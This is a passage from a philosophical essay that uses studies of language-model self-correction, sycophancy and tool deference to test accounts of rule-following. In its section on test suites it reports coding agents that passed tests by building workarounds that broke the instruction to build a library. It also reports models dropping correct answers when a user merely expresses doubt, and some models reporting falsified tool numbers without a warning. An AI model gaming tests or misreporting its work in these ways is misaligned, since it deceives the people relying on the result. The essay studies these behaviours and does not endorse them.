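A model can also reach the right answer without rejecting the wrong one. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted false claims, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. They counted a correction only if the model named the false claim and rejected it. Llama-3.3-70B did this in none of 30 arithmetic cases, but in 87 percent of them when the same claim also appeared in a block labelled as the system's memory. Chen and colleagues note that models often silently worked out the right final answer without mentioning the false claim. If a model does this during revision, the benchmark records a repair even though the model has not explicitly withdrawn anything.

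The 14 open models in *Self-Correction Bench* reached the right answer after an error 64.5 percent less often, on average, when the error was in their own output than when it was in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* treats this as evidence that models can recognise the errors but don't use that ability on their own work. That seems right for inserted errors like 1 + 1 = 3, but it applies less well to errors that models make themselves. Models caught only 4 to 11 percent of the mistakes they had made and left uncorrected when these were presented in a user's message.

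A model's account of its mistake, even a detailed one, may not come from the ability it uses to avoid that mistake. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written short answers about happiness, and the models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and several models usually assigned it to an adult. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices.

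DeepSeek V4 acknowledged stereotyping most often. A word beginning with "stereotyp" appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, and in the passages Lee read, the model was describing its own reasoning. Yet in the sessions where the models saw the three answers without any background, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy of the six (23 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing) and the highest average confidence (88 percent). It had more errors to explain than the best models, but Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were not much more accurate than DeepSeek V4, and such words appeared in only 5 of 113 and 2 of 114 of their explanations, respectively.

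DeepSeek V4 had no chance to learn from its explanations, because it kept no memory between sessions. The result is also limited to three short texts and a count of one word stem. Lee proposes a more direct test: presenting the answers again in a new order within the same conversation, after the model has explained its error. A model can write a convincing diagnosis when told it was wrong, but until someone runs this test, we don't know whether the diagnosis changes what the model does next. Similarly, the critique in a Self-Refine loop may describe a mistake accurately without being the reason for the revision.

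### Spending the same effort on new attempts

If revising an answer only amounts to sampling a second one, sampling again without any critique should work about as well. Huang and colleagues ran an early version of this test when they compared debate with majority voting. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, matched token use more closely by counting every token a method generated and comparing the method with a majority vote that used the same number. Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

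No method reliably outperformed voting in any of the 36 comparisons. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine scored 88.7 percent on GSM8K and voting scored 92.3. On MATH-500, Self-Refine scored 66.7 and voting scored 73.0.

Mirzaei's table also shows that Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as a single step-by-step answer in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, which we would not expect if the revisions were second draws. Repairs and losses could have cancelled out once or twice, but it's more likely that most answers went through three rounds of critique without changing, which looks more like copying. In a separate test of Reflexion, the smallest model also judged its own answer correct on every question, although 39 of its 150 GSM8K answers and 81 of its 150 MATH-500 answers were wrong.

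In another comparison, Mirzaei drew eight answers to each question and either asked the model to choose the best or took the most common one. Both methods used the same eight answers, so any difference in score came from the model's judgment. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.0 percent when it chose the answer and 69.3 percent when the most common answer was used. At 7 billion parameters, the gap was two points or less and could have been chance. A larger model might choose better answers than counting does, but Mirzaei didn't test one.

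A revision can be a correction even if revising does worse than taking a vote. Smith might do worse by checking her sum than by taking the most common answer from eight fresh attempts, but she still corrects herself when she catches the missing 1. Comparisons at equal compute help an engineer decide how to use tokens, but to test the correction account, it's more useful to keep the revision step and remove only the critique.

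In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) tested revision with and without a written critique, and their results are more favourable to revision. They drew eight solutions to each problem, put each through four rounds of critique and revision, and then took a vote. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 58.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 29.4 percent for a vote among eight unrevised solutions, though each revised solution took 13 model calls instead of one. With only the critique removed, accuracy was still 55.6 percent, so about 26 points of the 29-point gain didn't require a written critique. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the critique added 1.2 points on the same benchmark.

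The revising step still received the earlier solution, so the model might have found mistakes without writing them down. But the small effect makes it hard to argue that a model revises because of the content of its critique. Bai and colleagues found a similarly small effect when they removed critiques from constitutional AI.

Feedback from a specially trained critic can matter more. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compared second attempts with and without such a critic in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Late in training, the average reward rose by 7.54 with the critic's feedback and by 0.23 when the agent tried again without it. But because the critic was trained for this purpose, its feedback is closer to a teacher's note than to Smith checking her own work.

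### Feedback with the content removed

Medical researchers give some patients a placebo to find out whether a drug does anything beyond the effect of taking a pill. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, applied the idea to three small coding models. When a program failed its tests, the model got up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions:

- the original task again, with no mention of the failed program
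- the failed program and a bare statement that it was incorrect
- the failed program and the actual test results
- the same test results, with an instruction to diagnose the failure before rewriting

The 1.5-billion-parameter model eventually solved 74.9 percent of the tasks when it started afresh and 68.8 percent in each of the other conditions. The 7-billion-parameter model solved between 80 and 83 percent in all four conditions. Providing the test results, which included the failing input and the expected output, did not measurably improve on the bare statement at any model size.

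Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an earlier attempt. Between 33 and 68 percent of new attempts were nearly identical to the previous one when the failed program was in the prompt, compared with 2 to 14 percent when it wasn't. The models often reproduced the program even though they had external feedback that it was wrong. If a model keeps an answer after an ordinary review, where nobody tells it the answer is wrong, that is even weaker evidence that it has checked and endorsed the answer.

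A stricter placebo would be a specific, well-written critique of a different problem. If revisions improved just as much with this critique as with the right one, the improvement could not depend on identifying the actual mistakes. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, ran a similar test on coding models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. On 40 hard tasks, prompts with real information about past errors led to 10 solutions that passed the visible tests, while prompts of the same form without the relevant content led to 12. Fine-tuning on errors paired with the correct tasks led to 8 solutions, compared with 10 when the pairings were scrambled. İşcan warns that this doesn't show the conditions to be equivalent, and a test with only 40 tasks could easily have missed a moderate benefit from real content.

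*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) swapped critiques between problems in training data. Models trained with relevant, unrelated and generic critiques scored 85.5, 85.6 and 85.7 percent respectively on GSM8K. Before this training, the model scored 85.3, so GSM8K left almost no room for a difference. No published study seems to have made the swap inside an ordinary Self-Refine loop, where a model criticises and revises its own answer.

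### Reviewing answers that are already right

Someone who can find mistakes should also be able to recognise when there are none. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separately measures how often a model keeps its right answers and how often it fixes its wrong ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Deepseek-7B-Chat tended to keep all their answers. Llama3-8B-Instruct and GLM4-9B-Chat often changed theirs, so they fixed more wrong answers but lost more right ones. Models therefore seem to differ partly in how readily they change an answer, whether or not it is wrong. Smith's habit of adding 10 whenever someone asks if she is sure would be an extreme case.

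More careful checking can make false alarms more common. Tyen and colleagues asked models to look for mistakes in a whole solution at once, one step at a time, and one step at a time with written reasoning. Accuracy on solutions without mistakes fell considerably from the first method to the last. They suggest that each check has some chance of reporting a mistake, so enough checks will eventually report one even in a correct solution.

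Existing harm rates don't fully settle whether revisions respond to mistakes, because a model's right and wrong answers usually belong to different questions, and the questions it gets right are probably easier. A better experiment would use the same question twice, once with a right answer to review and once with a wrong one, and would also measure how often a fresh attempt gives each answer. None of the studies above reports all of these figures. Stav and colleagues' satisfiability test comes closest. In that test, Claude Haiku 4.5 spoiled none of its correct assignments when revising, whereas a second draw spoiled some. It also repaired most of the incorrect ones, which copying its first answers can't explain. On that task, the revisions seem to have responded to mistakes.

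## Whether the revised answer depends on the prompt, the order and the number of rounds

The correction account defines the rule a speaker follows by the answer she would settle on, so her revisions must lead to a single answer as well as respond to real mistakes. If Smith would settle on 38 when prompted to check in one way and on 28 when prompted in another way, her readiness to correct herself doesn't determine which answer is right by her rule.

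### Arriving at different answers

The problem is familiar from Johnson and Nado's complete-information account, on which a word means what a fully informed speaker would apply it to. Henry Jackman's example is the name "Grant's zebra", which naturalists introduced around 1820 for a kind of zebra native to Kenya. A few years later, they named a different-looking kind in what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They then discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and that one kind changes gradually into the other, so they classed both as races of one species. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi before Zimbabwe, they would probably have concluded that Grant's zebra lived across most of East Africa and changed gradually towards the south. The name "Grant's zebra" would then have covered the whole species.

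The naturalists could end up with the same facts in both histories and still apply the name to different animals, even though their dispositions in 1820 were the same in both. So those dispositions and all the relevant facts together don't determine whether a zebra in Zimbabwe was a Grant's zebra.

A defender could reply that the naturalists could also learn about the order of discovery. If they heard about both histories, they might agree on one classification or drop both names. But they might also prefer the names they were already using, so it seems optimistic to assume they would always agree.

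What a speaker learns first can also affect which view she settles on. On the complete-information account, a person has all the relevant information once nothing further would change how he uses a word, even if he is just stubborn. A man who applies "God" only to the sun, and whom no evidence or argument could move, meets this condition. A woman in the same religion is still open to persuasion, but she would stop listening if she learned that her leaders think all outsiders are trying to deceive the faithful. Had she learned something else first, she might have ended up using the word differently and been just as hard to move. Unlike the naturalists, she would not learn the same facts in both cases, because in each case her view would be fixed before she reached the facts from the other.

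In the notation for Smith's sums, a stopping point is a settled answer, and a sum can have two of them:

r(28) = 28

r(38) = 38

This Smith keeps whichever answer she happens to write first. If she has two ways of checking, r₁ and r₂, their order can matter, because r₂(r₁(28)) needn't equal r₁(r₂(28)). Anthropic's 2022 pipeline drew its principles in random order. In the grocery-store example, the model wrote in its third critique that the answer should mention the law, but after its fourth critique it wrote a version without that mention. If the principles behind those two critiques had been drawn in the opposite order, the mention might well have stayed.

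### Tests that create or remove a disposition

Checking Smith's work could also change the disposition we are trying to find. Handfield and Bird discuss conditions that do this in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. A *fink* removes a disposition as soon as the test for it begins. In David Lewis's example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and makes it unbreakable if anyone strikes it, before it can shatter, so striking the glass won't show that it was fragile. A fink can also create a disposition that was absent until the test.

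Two related cases are the *antidote*, which leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect, and the *mimic*, which produces the effect without the disposition. For example, a grenade attached to an iron pot is a mimic because the pot breaks when struck, though it isn't fragile.

A pupil who has never heard of carrying might work out how to do it when a teacher asks what happened to the 1. She then writes 38, but she had no disposition to carry before the question. A nervous pupil might get a sum right, then change to a wrong answer as soon as someone asks her to check it.

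C. B. Martin and John Heil used finks and antidotes to defend the dispositional account against the error objection. Someone who answers 456 to 189 + 277 may have been disposed to give the sum, 466, all along, while something interfered. Handfield and Bird accept this when the interference comes from outside, such as a loud noise. But people often make mistakes because of their own poor memory or concentration. If a sorcerer altered a fragile glass itself so that it would always harden when struck, the glass would no longer be fragile. Handfield and Bird argue that, similarly, someone whose own lasting shortcomings make her forget to carry the 1 doesn't have the disposition to give the sum. They allow that a temporary cause, such as drink, leaves the disposition in place.

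One could insist that Smith has both a disposition to answer 466 and a disposition to answer 456. That again raises Guardo's question of why one of them should fix her rule and not the other, which Handfield and Bird call the *privileging problem*. They think it may have a solution, but they knew of no defender of the dispositional account who had started to look for one. The correction account can be read as an attempt, since it privileges second-order dispositions. But if Smith would correct herself differently in response to different requests, the same problem arises for her second-order dispositions.

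Handfield and Bird also point out that we have to be clear about *what* has a disposition. They don't discuss language models, but the point seems to apply there too. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but the pile together with its moderating rods and a mechanism that drops them in time is not. Suppose a user writes "I think that's wrong" and a model gives up a right answer. The message came from outside the model, so the model may still be disposed to give the right answer, with the message acting as an antidote. But if a pipeline always sends this message, the message is part of the system, and the system as a whole is not disposed to return the right answer. A model and the pipeline built around it could therefore follow different rules.

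This only partly helps someone who wants to trust first answers. The tendency to give way is internal to the model and lasts as long as the model's parameters do, so on Handfield and Bird's reasoning we can't say that the model is really disposed to stand by its answer.

### Five ways to ask for a review

Zhang measured how much the wording of the request matters. Eleven models reviewed their answers to the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ under five different instructions, starting from the same first answers each time. The "stay" prompt encouraged the model to keep its answer unless something directly contradicted it, and the "switch" prompt encouraged it to change its answer if the earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness. "Hard-stay" and "hard-switch" were more forceful versions of these prompts. A "neutral" prompt asked the model to check for internal consistency.

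Average accuracy fell under all five prompts, and least under the neutral one. More forceful instructions to switch led the models to change more right answers to wrong ones, and the extra corrections didn't make up for the loss. Zhang also measured the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the correct answer, and reviewing often lowered it.

The neutral prompt wasn't entirely neutral, because it told the model not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. The two stay prompts urged more caution but led to larger losses, so this warning may not explain why the neutral prompt's loss was small. The larger losses are a little odd, since a model that kept every answer would have lost nothing. Zhang gives no margins of error for the five prompts, so some of the differences may be chance.

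Since the first answers were fixed, differences between the revised ones must come from the prompt or from chance. If a model keeps "yes" after one prompt and changes it to "no" after another, it has given both possible answers on reflection, and we need a reason to prefer one prompt to the other. We could choose the neutral prompt because it lowers accuracy the least, but then we are using the answer key to decide which revised answers count.

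A defender might choose the fairest prompt instead. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) identifies two critical factors in successful self-correction, fair prompts and a temperature of zero. A request that assumes the answer is wrong is clearly unfair, even to someone who doesn't know the right answer. It's less clear how strongly a fair request should warn against unnecessary changes. Zhang's neutral and stay prompts differ mainly in this respect, and it's hard to see which of them better meets Smith's own standard.

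### When someone merely expresses doubt

A user can press a model to change its answer without giving a reason. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The model got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation with different user messages. The software always picked the most likely token, so differences between the rows of this table come from the messages, not random sampling.

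| The user's next message | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again, with a warning not to change unless sure | 5 | 0 |
| "Again, briefly" | 12 | 4 |
| Agrees, and asks again | 8 | 2 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |

The prompt "I think that's wrong" contains no information about the question, yet it led the model to abandon 60 percent of its right answers and correct only 15 percent of its wrong ones. Accuracy fell from 59.5 percent to 30 percent. At those rates, expressing doubt would raise accuracy only for a model that started below about 20 percent.

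The model answered 114 of the 200 questions correctly after the cautious request and 60 after the expression of doubt. So on at least 54 questions, it was right after the request and wrong after the doubt. Both messages ask the model to think again without suggesting an answer. Tran describes the effect of the doubt as closer to added randomness than to a change of view, which is a reason not to count it as a correction.

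Tran recounts that Laban and colleagues had already shown in their FlipFlop experiment that asking "Are you sure?" makes models change their answers and lowers their accuracy. The newer experiment separates the effect of expressing doubt from the effect of any answer suggested along with it.

The last two rows of the table resemble the test for whether Smith has a standard of her own, which was to suggest 38 and 48 to her and see whether she accepts only one. Qwen2.5-7B switched to the right answer in 70 percent of the cases where the user stated it, and left a right answer in 65 percent of the cases where the user stated a wrong one. In this respect it seems rather like the suggestible person in Kripke's argument. Phi-4, by contrast, corrected 50 of its roughly 60 wrong answers when the user called its answer wrong and named the right one, but changed only 8 of its roughly 140 right answers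 when the user did the same with a wrong one. The two figures come from different questions, and a model probably has more information about the ones it got right. Still, Phi-4 seems to select between suggestions.

Wrong answers can also be stable. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 81 wrong answers became right after the cautious request. When Tran kept repeating the request, the model had corrected only 3 of them by the tenth turn. Asking the original question again in a new conversation corrected none, as expected when the software always picks the most likely token. But when the user supplied the right answer, the model accepted it for 75 to 95 percent of these questions, depending on the wording.

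If the cautious request is the right kind of review, most of these errors look settled, and the correction account implies that they weren't errors by the model's own rule, but if the review should include telling the model the facts, most of them were ordinary mistakes. For trivia, the complete-information account favours telling the model the facts, because someone who gets a capital city wrong usually lacks a fact rather than misapplying a rule. For sums, as with Smith, it's much harder to say which fact is missing.

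The figures for doubt come from one small open model, and most of Tran's results are exploratory. The first experiments did not support the hypotheses Tran had registered beforehand. There is better evidence that wrong answers persist. In two later studies with plans fixed in advance, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, messages that contained no answer each corrected less than 15 percent of the persistent errors under the planned scoring method.

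Developers can also treat a change of answer as a reason to trust neither version. *Second Guess* (2026) describes a method in which a model answers a multiple-choice question with four options, then answers it again with "I don't know" added as a fifth. If the two answers match, the software keeps that answer. If the model gives any other answer the second time, the software records "I don't know". A philosopher could similarly say that a model has no settled answer to a question if a small change in the wording reverses its answer. This avoids choosing which prompt should count, but it may leave gaps in the rule wherever someone can find a prompt that changes the model's answer.

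### Stable scores and stable answers

Differences between prompts may fade if the model keeps reviewing its work. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that results settle over repeated rounds. They used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, for four text tasks and GPT-4 for two tasks with images. The text tasks included avoiding stereotypes in multiple-choice answers and completing sentences without toxic language. They ran ten rounds on the sentence-writing tasks and five on the others. Multiple-choice scores typically levelled off after one round, and toxicity scores after about six. They had reported the same pattern in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (2024).

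The score that levels off covers the whole task, and it can stay steady while the individual answers keep changing. In the toxicity task, the prompt asks after each round for another completion that is less toxic than the last, so the model has no option to keep its previous answer. It may produce ten different sentences with the same low toxicity, and none of them is settled in the sense that the correction account requires.

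In the stereotype task, by contrast, the prompt lets the model keep its answer if it is very confident that the answer isn't biased. The score reached its best level in the first round and stayed there. The individual answers may have stayed the same too, but Liu and colleagues report scores and don't track individual answers across rounds.

They also found that the model's uncertainty fell over the rounds. For the toxicity task, this means that the possible completions at a given round became more alike in meaning. That is some evidence of stability in Warren's sense, since the model would give much the same answer if it repeated the round from the same starting point. It doesn't show that the model would keep the answer when asked to review it again, which Blackburn's sense requires.

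The end point also depends on the instruction. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic text and used it to measure how closely Zephyr's internal states matched the toxic or non-toxic direction. The states moved towards the non-toxic side and levelled off when every round included an instruction to be less toxic, and they levelled off on the toxic side when every round included an instruction to be more toxic. The same model therefore has at least two stopping points, but this doesn't mean it has two standards of toxicity, because it was told to do different things.

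In another run, the researchers inserted toxic instructions at rounds 2, 5 and 8 of a sequence of moral ones. The model's internal states immediately became more toxic, despite the earlier moral instructions. Liu and colleagues call the effect of moral instructions irreversible, but this result suggests that it lasts only while the instructions stay the same. It also suggests that order matters. If the latest instruction has such a strong effect, the same ten instructions would probably leave the model in a different state with a toxic one last than with it first. The researchers didn't test different orders.

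### Revising again and again at constant rates

If Llama-3.1-8B's harm and recovery rates on GSM8K stayed constant, repeated revision would move its accuracy towards the break-even level of about 65 percent from any starting point. The table gives the resulting accuracy after each round for three starting points.

| Round | All wrong at first | 17.4% right at first (as measured) | All right at first |
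|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 17.4% | 100% |
| 1 | 35.0% | 43.0% | 80.9% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 54.7% | 72.1% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 60.1% | 68.1% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 63.7% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 64.6% | 64.6% | 64.7% |

After ten rounds, the starting point hardly matters. Each further round would leave accuracy the same but switch about a quarter of the 1,319 answers between right and wrong, so stopping after eleven rounds instead of ten would change which problems the model got right. A right answer would stay right for about five rounds on average, and only 12 percent of right answers would stay right for ten.

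This is only an illustration, because Zhang ran a single round of revision and the real rates might change in later rounds. Zhang's data would look the same if every revised answer were already settled, in which case the model's accuracy would stay at 43 percent.

Yang and colleagues tested Llama3-8B, an earlier relative of the model in Zhang's audit, over several rounds. They chose its starting answers so that its initial accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and its accuracy approached the same level each time. This makes it unlikely that many questions had both a right and a wrong stopping point, because a model that started with the right answers to those questions would have kept them and finished with a higher score. The result gives the correction account some support, but it doesn't settle what happens on individual questions. Each question could have a single settled answer, right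 for some questions and wrong for others, or the model could keep switching between answers, as in the calculation.

Their other measurements suggest that the answers were switching rather than settling. The harm and recovery rates for Llama3-8B stayed nearly constant over the rounds. If its answers had been settling, both rates should have fallen towards zero, because a settled answer no longer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The set-up probably encouraged switching, because each prompt contained only the latest answer, so the model couldn't take into account how many earlier reviews had left that answer unchanged. In Self-Refine, where the prompt includes the earlier attempts, the rates might well change from round to round.

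Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness but doesn't guarantee that the answer will stop changing. If the prompt contains only the question and the latest answer, the model will then always replace a given answer with the same one. It might reach an answer that it keeps, or it might alternate endlessly between two answers, such as 28 and 38.

A defender could stop requiring the model to settle on an answer, and instead use the answer it gives most often over many rounds. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) applies similar mathematics to repeated revision, and shows that most solutions will eventually be right if the model is more likely to correct a wrong solution than to spoil a right one. Llama-3.1-8B meets that condition. If its rates were the same for every problem, it would answer each one correctly in about two-thirds of the later rounds. Its most frequent answer would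 then always be the correct sum, and the defender would count its other answers as slips.

But this result depends on every problem having the same rates. If the model tends to lose the right answer on sums with long carries, its most frequent answers to those sums will be wrong, yet by this standard they will be correct applications of its rule. The proposal also changes what the account is about. Smith's 38 was supposed to show her rule because she would not give it up, whereas a model that keeps returning to an answer also keeps giving it up.

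## Outside feedback, training on revisions, and whose rule results

Engineers commonly make a model's revisions more reliable by giving it outside information as it revises or by training it to revise better. Either method can make answers more accurate by the task's standard, but the correction account also requires a correction to come from the speaker's own standard. If Smith copies 38 from a calculator, or writes it after a month of drill, her answer may show only what the calculator's makers or her teacher mean by "+".

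### How a tool enters the loop

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of tool-assisted revision. It uses the usual critique-and-revise loop, except that the model can send text to a tool while writing the critique, and the software adds the tool's reply to the critique before the model revises. For factual questions, the model wrote a Google query and received up to 400 characters from the top page. For mathematics, it wrote a short program, and a Python interpreter returned an error message or the program's result.

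The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Before revision | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (factual questions) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| TabMWP (problems about tables) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

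Search accounts for most of the gain on the factual questions, where the model may have lacked a fact. On the mathematics, most of the gain came without the interpreter. An interpreter does the arithmetic correctly but doesn't check whether the program suits the problem, which still depends on the model. If the model adds two prices where it should subtract them, the interpreter returns their sum.

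A test suite can catch that kind of mistake because its author has decided in advance what the program should do. The repair agent in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) edits code, runs the tests, and receives either the message "All tests passed" or details of the failure, such as a record of where the program stopped.

The details in outside feedback may affect whether a revision succeeds. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), İşcan studied 290 pairings of a programming task with a small model where all eight earlier attempts had failed the visible tests. Each pairing got four more attempts under each condition. Showing the model its failed program led to 8 solutions. Adding generic bullet points led to 11, and adding facts from the failed tests led to 26. But fresh attempts that didn't use the failed program also led to 26, so the facts may only have made up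 for the harm of showing it. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the advantage of real facts over generic text reversed in a small separate sample.

### Deferring to a calculator

Suppose Smith uses a calculator for every sum above 100. She still seems to mean addition, because she uses the calculator to find sums. If it displayed 5 for 68 + 57, she would conclude that it was broken. She is ready to overrule the calculator, which shows that she has her own standard, even though she rarely applies it.

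Suppose she would accept any number the calculator displays. Her settled answers would then fit whatever function it computes, even quaddition if an engineer rewired it. On the correction account, the engineer would have changed her rule without her noticing. It seems more natural to say that she reports the calculator's answers and has no rule of her own for these sums.

We can tell these two cases apart by giving someone a faulty calculator. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 models and 300 arithmetic problems in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. The models ran programs to get their results, and the software secretly multiplied or divided each number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign half the time.

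The researchers also had each model try the problems without the tool, and counted a problem as one the model could solve if it answered correctly in at least two of three attempts. On those problems, the models still gave the falsified number as their final answer 33.5 percent of the time on average. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Right without the tool | Falsified number adopted on problems it could solve |
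|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 94.0% | 7.1% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.7% |

Four of these models are about equally good at arithmetic, yet GPT-5.4-nano adopted the false number about thirteen times as often as Muse Glimmer. Arithmetic skill is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model would overrule a calculator.

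Even the more deferential models didn't accept every false number. Across all the models, the adoption rate was about half when the false number had the right sign, which implies a much lower rate when the sign was wrong. Some models worked out the correct value in their reasoning and then reported the false one without a warning. Perhaps these models treated the task as reporting what the program printed, even when it looked wrong. In that case, the false number isn't an arithmetic error. This would fit the finding that models adopted the same false numbers much less often when a user supplied them.

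Models can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a correct tool result. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examines four models on four datasets and reports that this caused at least 15 percent of the errors in every combination. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes cases in which Python returned the right value and the model then changed its answer to a wrong option. So we can't assume that a model with a calculator follows the calculator's rule, because its answers may also depend on its own reasoning and on which of the two results it uses.

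Deference is easier to defend for facts, since a search result may be more recent than the model's training, but this reason doesn't apply to facts that don't change. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tool, but several switched to Albert II after reading falsified search results. In a smaller test, falsified results also replaced 33 to 40 percent of the answers that larger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) got right on their own.

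### Tests that someone else wrote

A test suite turns part of what its writer wants into a standard that software can apply. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, studied what happens to the requirements that the tests leave out. They gave two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, a working data table for websites and asked them to rebuild it in a different framework as a library of reusable parts. The instructions explicitly ruled out a one-off demonstration page. A suite of 222 tests checked whether the new table behaved like the old one by operating a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

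In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other twelve, the agents could run the tests and see the names of those that failed. Eleven did so, and all ended with 221 or 222 passes. But in seven of these, the page contained its own version of something the library should have provided. In one run, GPT-5.5 put everything into a single 1,758-line file, with no library, and passed 221 tests.

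Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run, disabling the library's code for resizing columns had no effect on the 29 resizing tests, because the page never used that code. In another run, the same change made 12 of them fail.

The agents' final programs therefore met the task standard almost perfectly, but many of them broke the written rule. As a rule inferred from these revisions, "make the tests pass" would fit better than "build a reusable library". The exceptions include four of Claude's six runs, which passed all 222 tests with a working library. We can't determine from the test results which rule an agent was following, because programs can pass with or without a working library.

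A defender of the correction account might prefer the model to write its own tests, so that the standard would be the model's. But tests that a model writes alongside faulty code tend to share the code's faults, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). If Smith forgets to carry, a test she writes for 19 + 19 may well require 28. The model could revise its tests, but then, as *ExecCritic* (2026) points out, the standard for accepting an answer changes during the repair. Tests written by people catch more of the model's mistakes because they express a standard that may not be the model's.

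### Correction as part of following a rule

Kripke's response to the sceptic makes this less of a problem. He asks when people may say that Smith means addition, and what use it is to say so, instead of looking for a fact about her that makes it true. A teacher says a child has learned to add once the child's answers agree with the teacher's often enough and the remaining mistakes are understandable. A shopper relies on the grocer to count apples as she does. Someone whose answers are too strange loses this trust. Smith may confidently say she means addition, but other people can correct her.

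On this *communal* answer, to count as following a rule, one must be open to correction by others. Smith still counts as adding when she accepts a colleague's correction. Likewise, a model that revises its sums after using a calculator could still count as adding, provided its answers agree with ours. A model that accepts falsified numbers would soon stop counting as adding, because it would agree with each person who gave it a different wrong answer, and nobody could rely on it.

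The communal answer doesn't rule out private self-correction. Kripke says we can describe Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, as following rules if we apply our own tests to what he does. We could apply the same tests to a model that reviews its own work.

Kripke explicitly rejects the view that the right answer is, by definition, whatever most people would say. That would be a dispositional theory about a community, with the same difficulties as one about a person. He denies that any set of dispositions, whether to give Smith's settled answers or everyone's, makes it true that Smith means addition. Instead, he describes how people decide whether to treat her as an adder. This is why the communal answer gives little support to the correction account.

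### When the checker is another judgment

Kripke's communal answer works well for sums because people who have learned to add nearly always agree. They can also check one method against another, for example by counting marbles when a calculator and a colleague give different answers to 19 + 19.

An independent check is harder to find for a principle such as avoiding harm. Gou and colleagues also used their loop to make text less toxic, using Perspective API, a service that scores text for insults, profanity and similar features. The critique was a sentence stating the highest score, for example that the text had 39 percent toxicity of insult. The model revised its text until the overall score fell below 10 percent or it had made four revisions.

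The researchers generated 25 continuations for each prompt. For ChatGPT, the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 50 percent fell from 19.2 to 4.0 percent. But Perspective API supplied both the corrections and the final scores. If it wrongly gave a high score to a harmless sentence about religion, the loop would remove the sentence and the result would count as an improvement. The experiment shows that ChatGPT can revise its text to lower its Perspective API scores, but not that it follows a rule against toxic language.

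When ChatGPT had to judge toxicity itself, the figure rose slightly, to 22.3 percent. It may have been bad at spotting toxic text, or it may have applied a somewhat different standard of toxicity well. In arithmetic, we could settle this by checking its answers independently, but here the only measurement comes from the service whose standard is in question.

We could ask people instead, and they would agree on some questions. Hardly anyone thinks an assistant should explain how to poison a neighbour. But people disagree about whether a joke is insulting or a warning is patronising, so which revisions count as corrections depends partly on who judges them. Anthropic's 2022 measurements have the same limitation, since the harmlessness scores came from a model trained on particular people's choices. People disagree about harm much more than about arithmetic, so a correction about harm often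 shows the corrector's standard more clearly than the model's.

### Training on revised answers

If a model is trained on revised answers, nobody has to supply corrections when it is in use. In constitutional AI, a helpful assistant wrote the revised answers, and Anthropic used them to train a different model. It started from a pretrained model, which had learned only to predict text, and fine-tuned it on requests paired with the revised answers. It also included ordinary helpful answers so that the new model would remain useful.

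Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to increase

P(revised answer | request)

This formula leaves out the earlier model's first answers and critiques. If the earlier model wrote y₀ at first and y₄ after four revisions, the new model learns to write something like y₄ as its first answer.

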